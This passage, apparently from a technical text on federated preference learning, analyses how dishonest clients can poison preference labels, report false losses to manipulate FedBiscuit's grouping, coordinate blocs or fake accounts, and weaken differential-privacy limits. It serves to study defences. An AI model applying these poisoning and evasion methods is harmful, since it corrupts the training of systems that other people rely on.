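Dishonest clients are harder to detect when they label preferences than when they label many other kinds of data. If a client labels a picture of a 3 as an 8, the server can find the resulting model's errors by testing it on a trusted set of pictures. A client that prefers long answers isn't wrong, and its update may look just like one from a client that chose the same labels dishonestly. The server could test selectors on pairs labeled by trusted annotators, but it would then tend to reject preferences that the annotators don't share.

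FedBiscuit's grouping is particularly vulnerable to false losses, because the server can't check them without the client's validation pairs. A client that reports false losses may end up in a group whose preferences it doesn't share. It may also push an honest client into a less suitable group, because the groups must be equal in size. In the earlier voting example, 19 of 53 clients were enough to decide a majority vote, and a coordinated bloc might do the same.

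If clients reported their losses honestly, grouping would be a partial defence, because clients with the same false preference would tend to train the same selector, which has only one vote. But dishonest clients may also misreport their losses.

Defences against dishonest clients can also conflict with privacy. The server normally needs the individual updates to take a median, but secure aggregation hides them. Yang and colleagues describe the conflict between protecting shared information and checking its quality as an open problem. Some cryptographic protocols let a client prove that its hidden update is within the clipping limit, but the proof doesn't show whether the labels were honest.

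User-level differential privacy reduces both leakage and distortion, because it limits the effect of any one client's data, whether or not the client is honest. The limit weakens when clients work together. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, one client can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, but five coordinated clients can make it up to 148 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. A person with many fake accounts could get around the limit this way. Requiring each client to be a verified device or organisation would make this harder, and the server wouldn't have to judge whose preferences are genuine.
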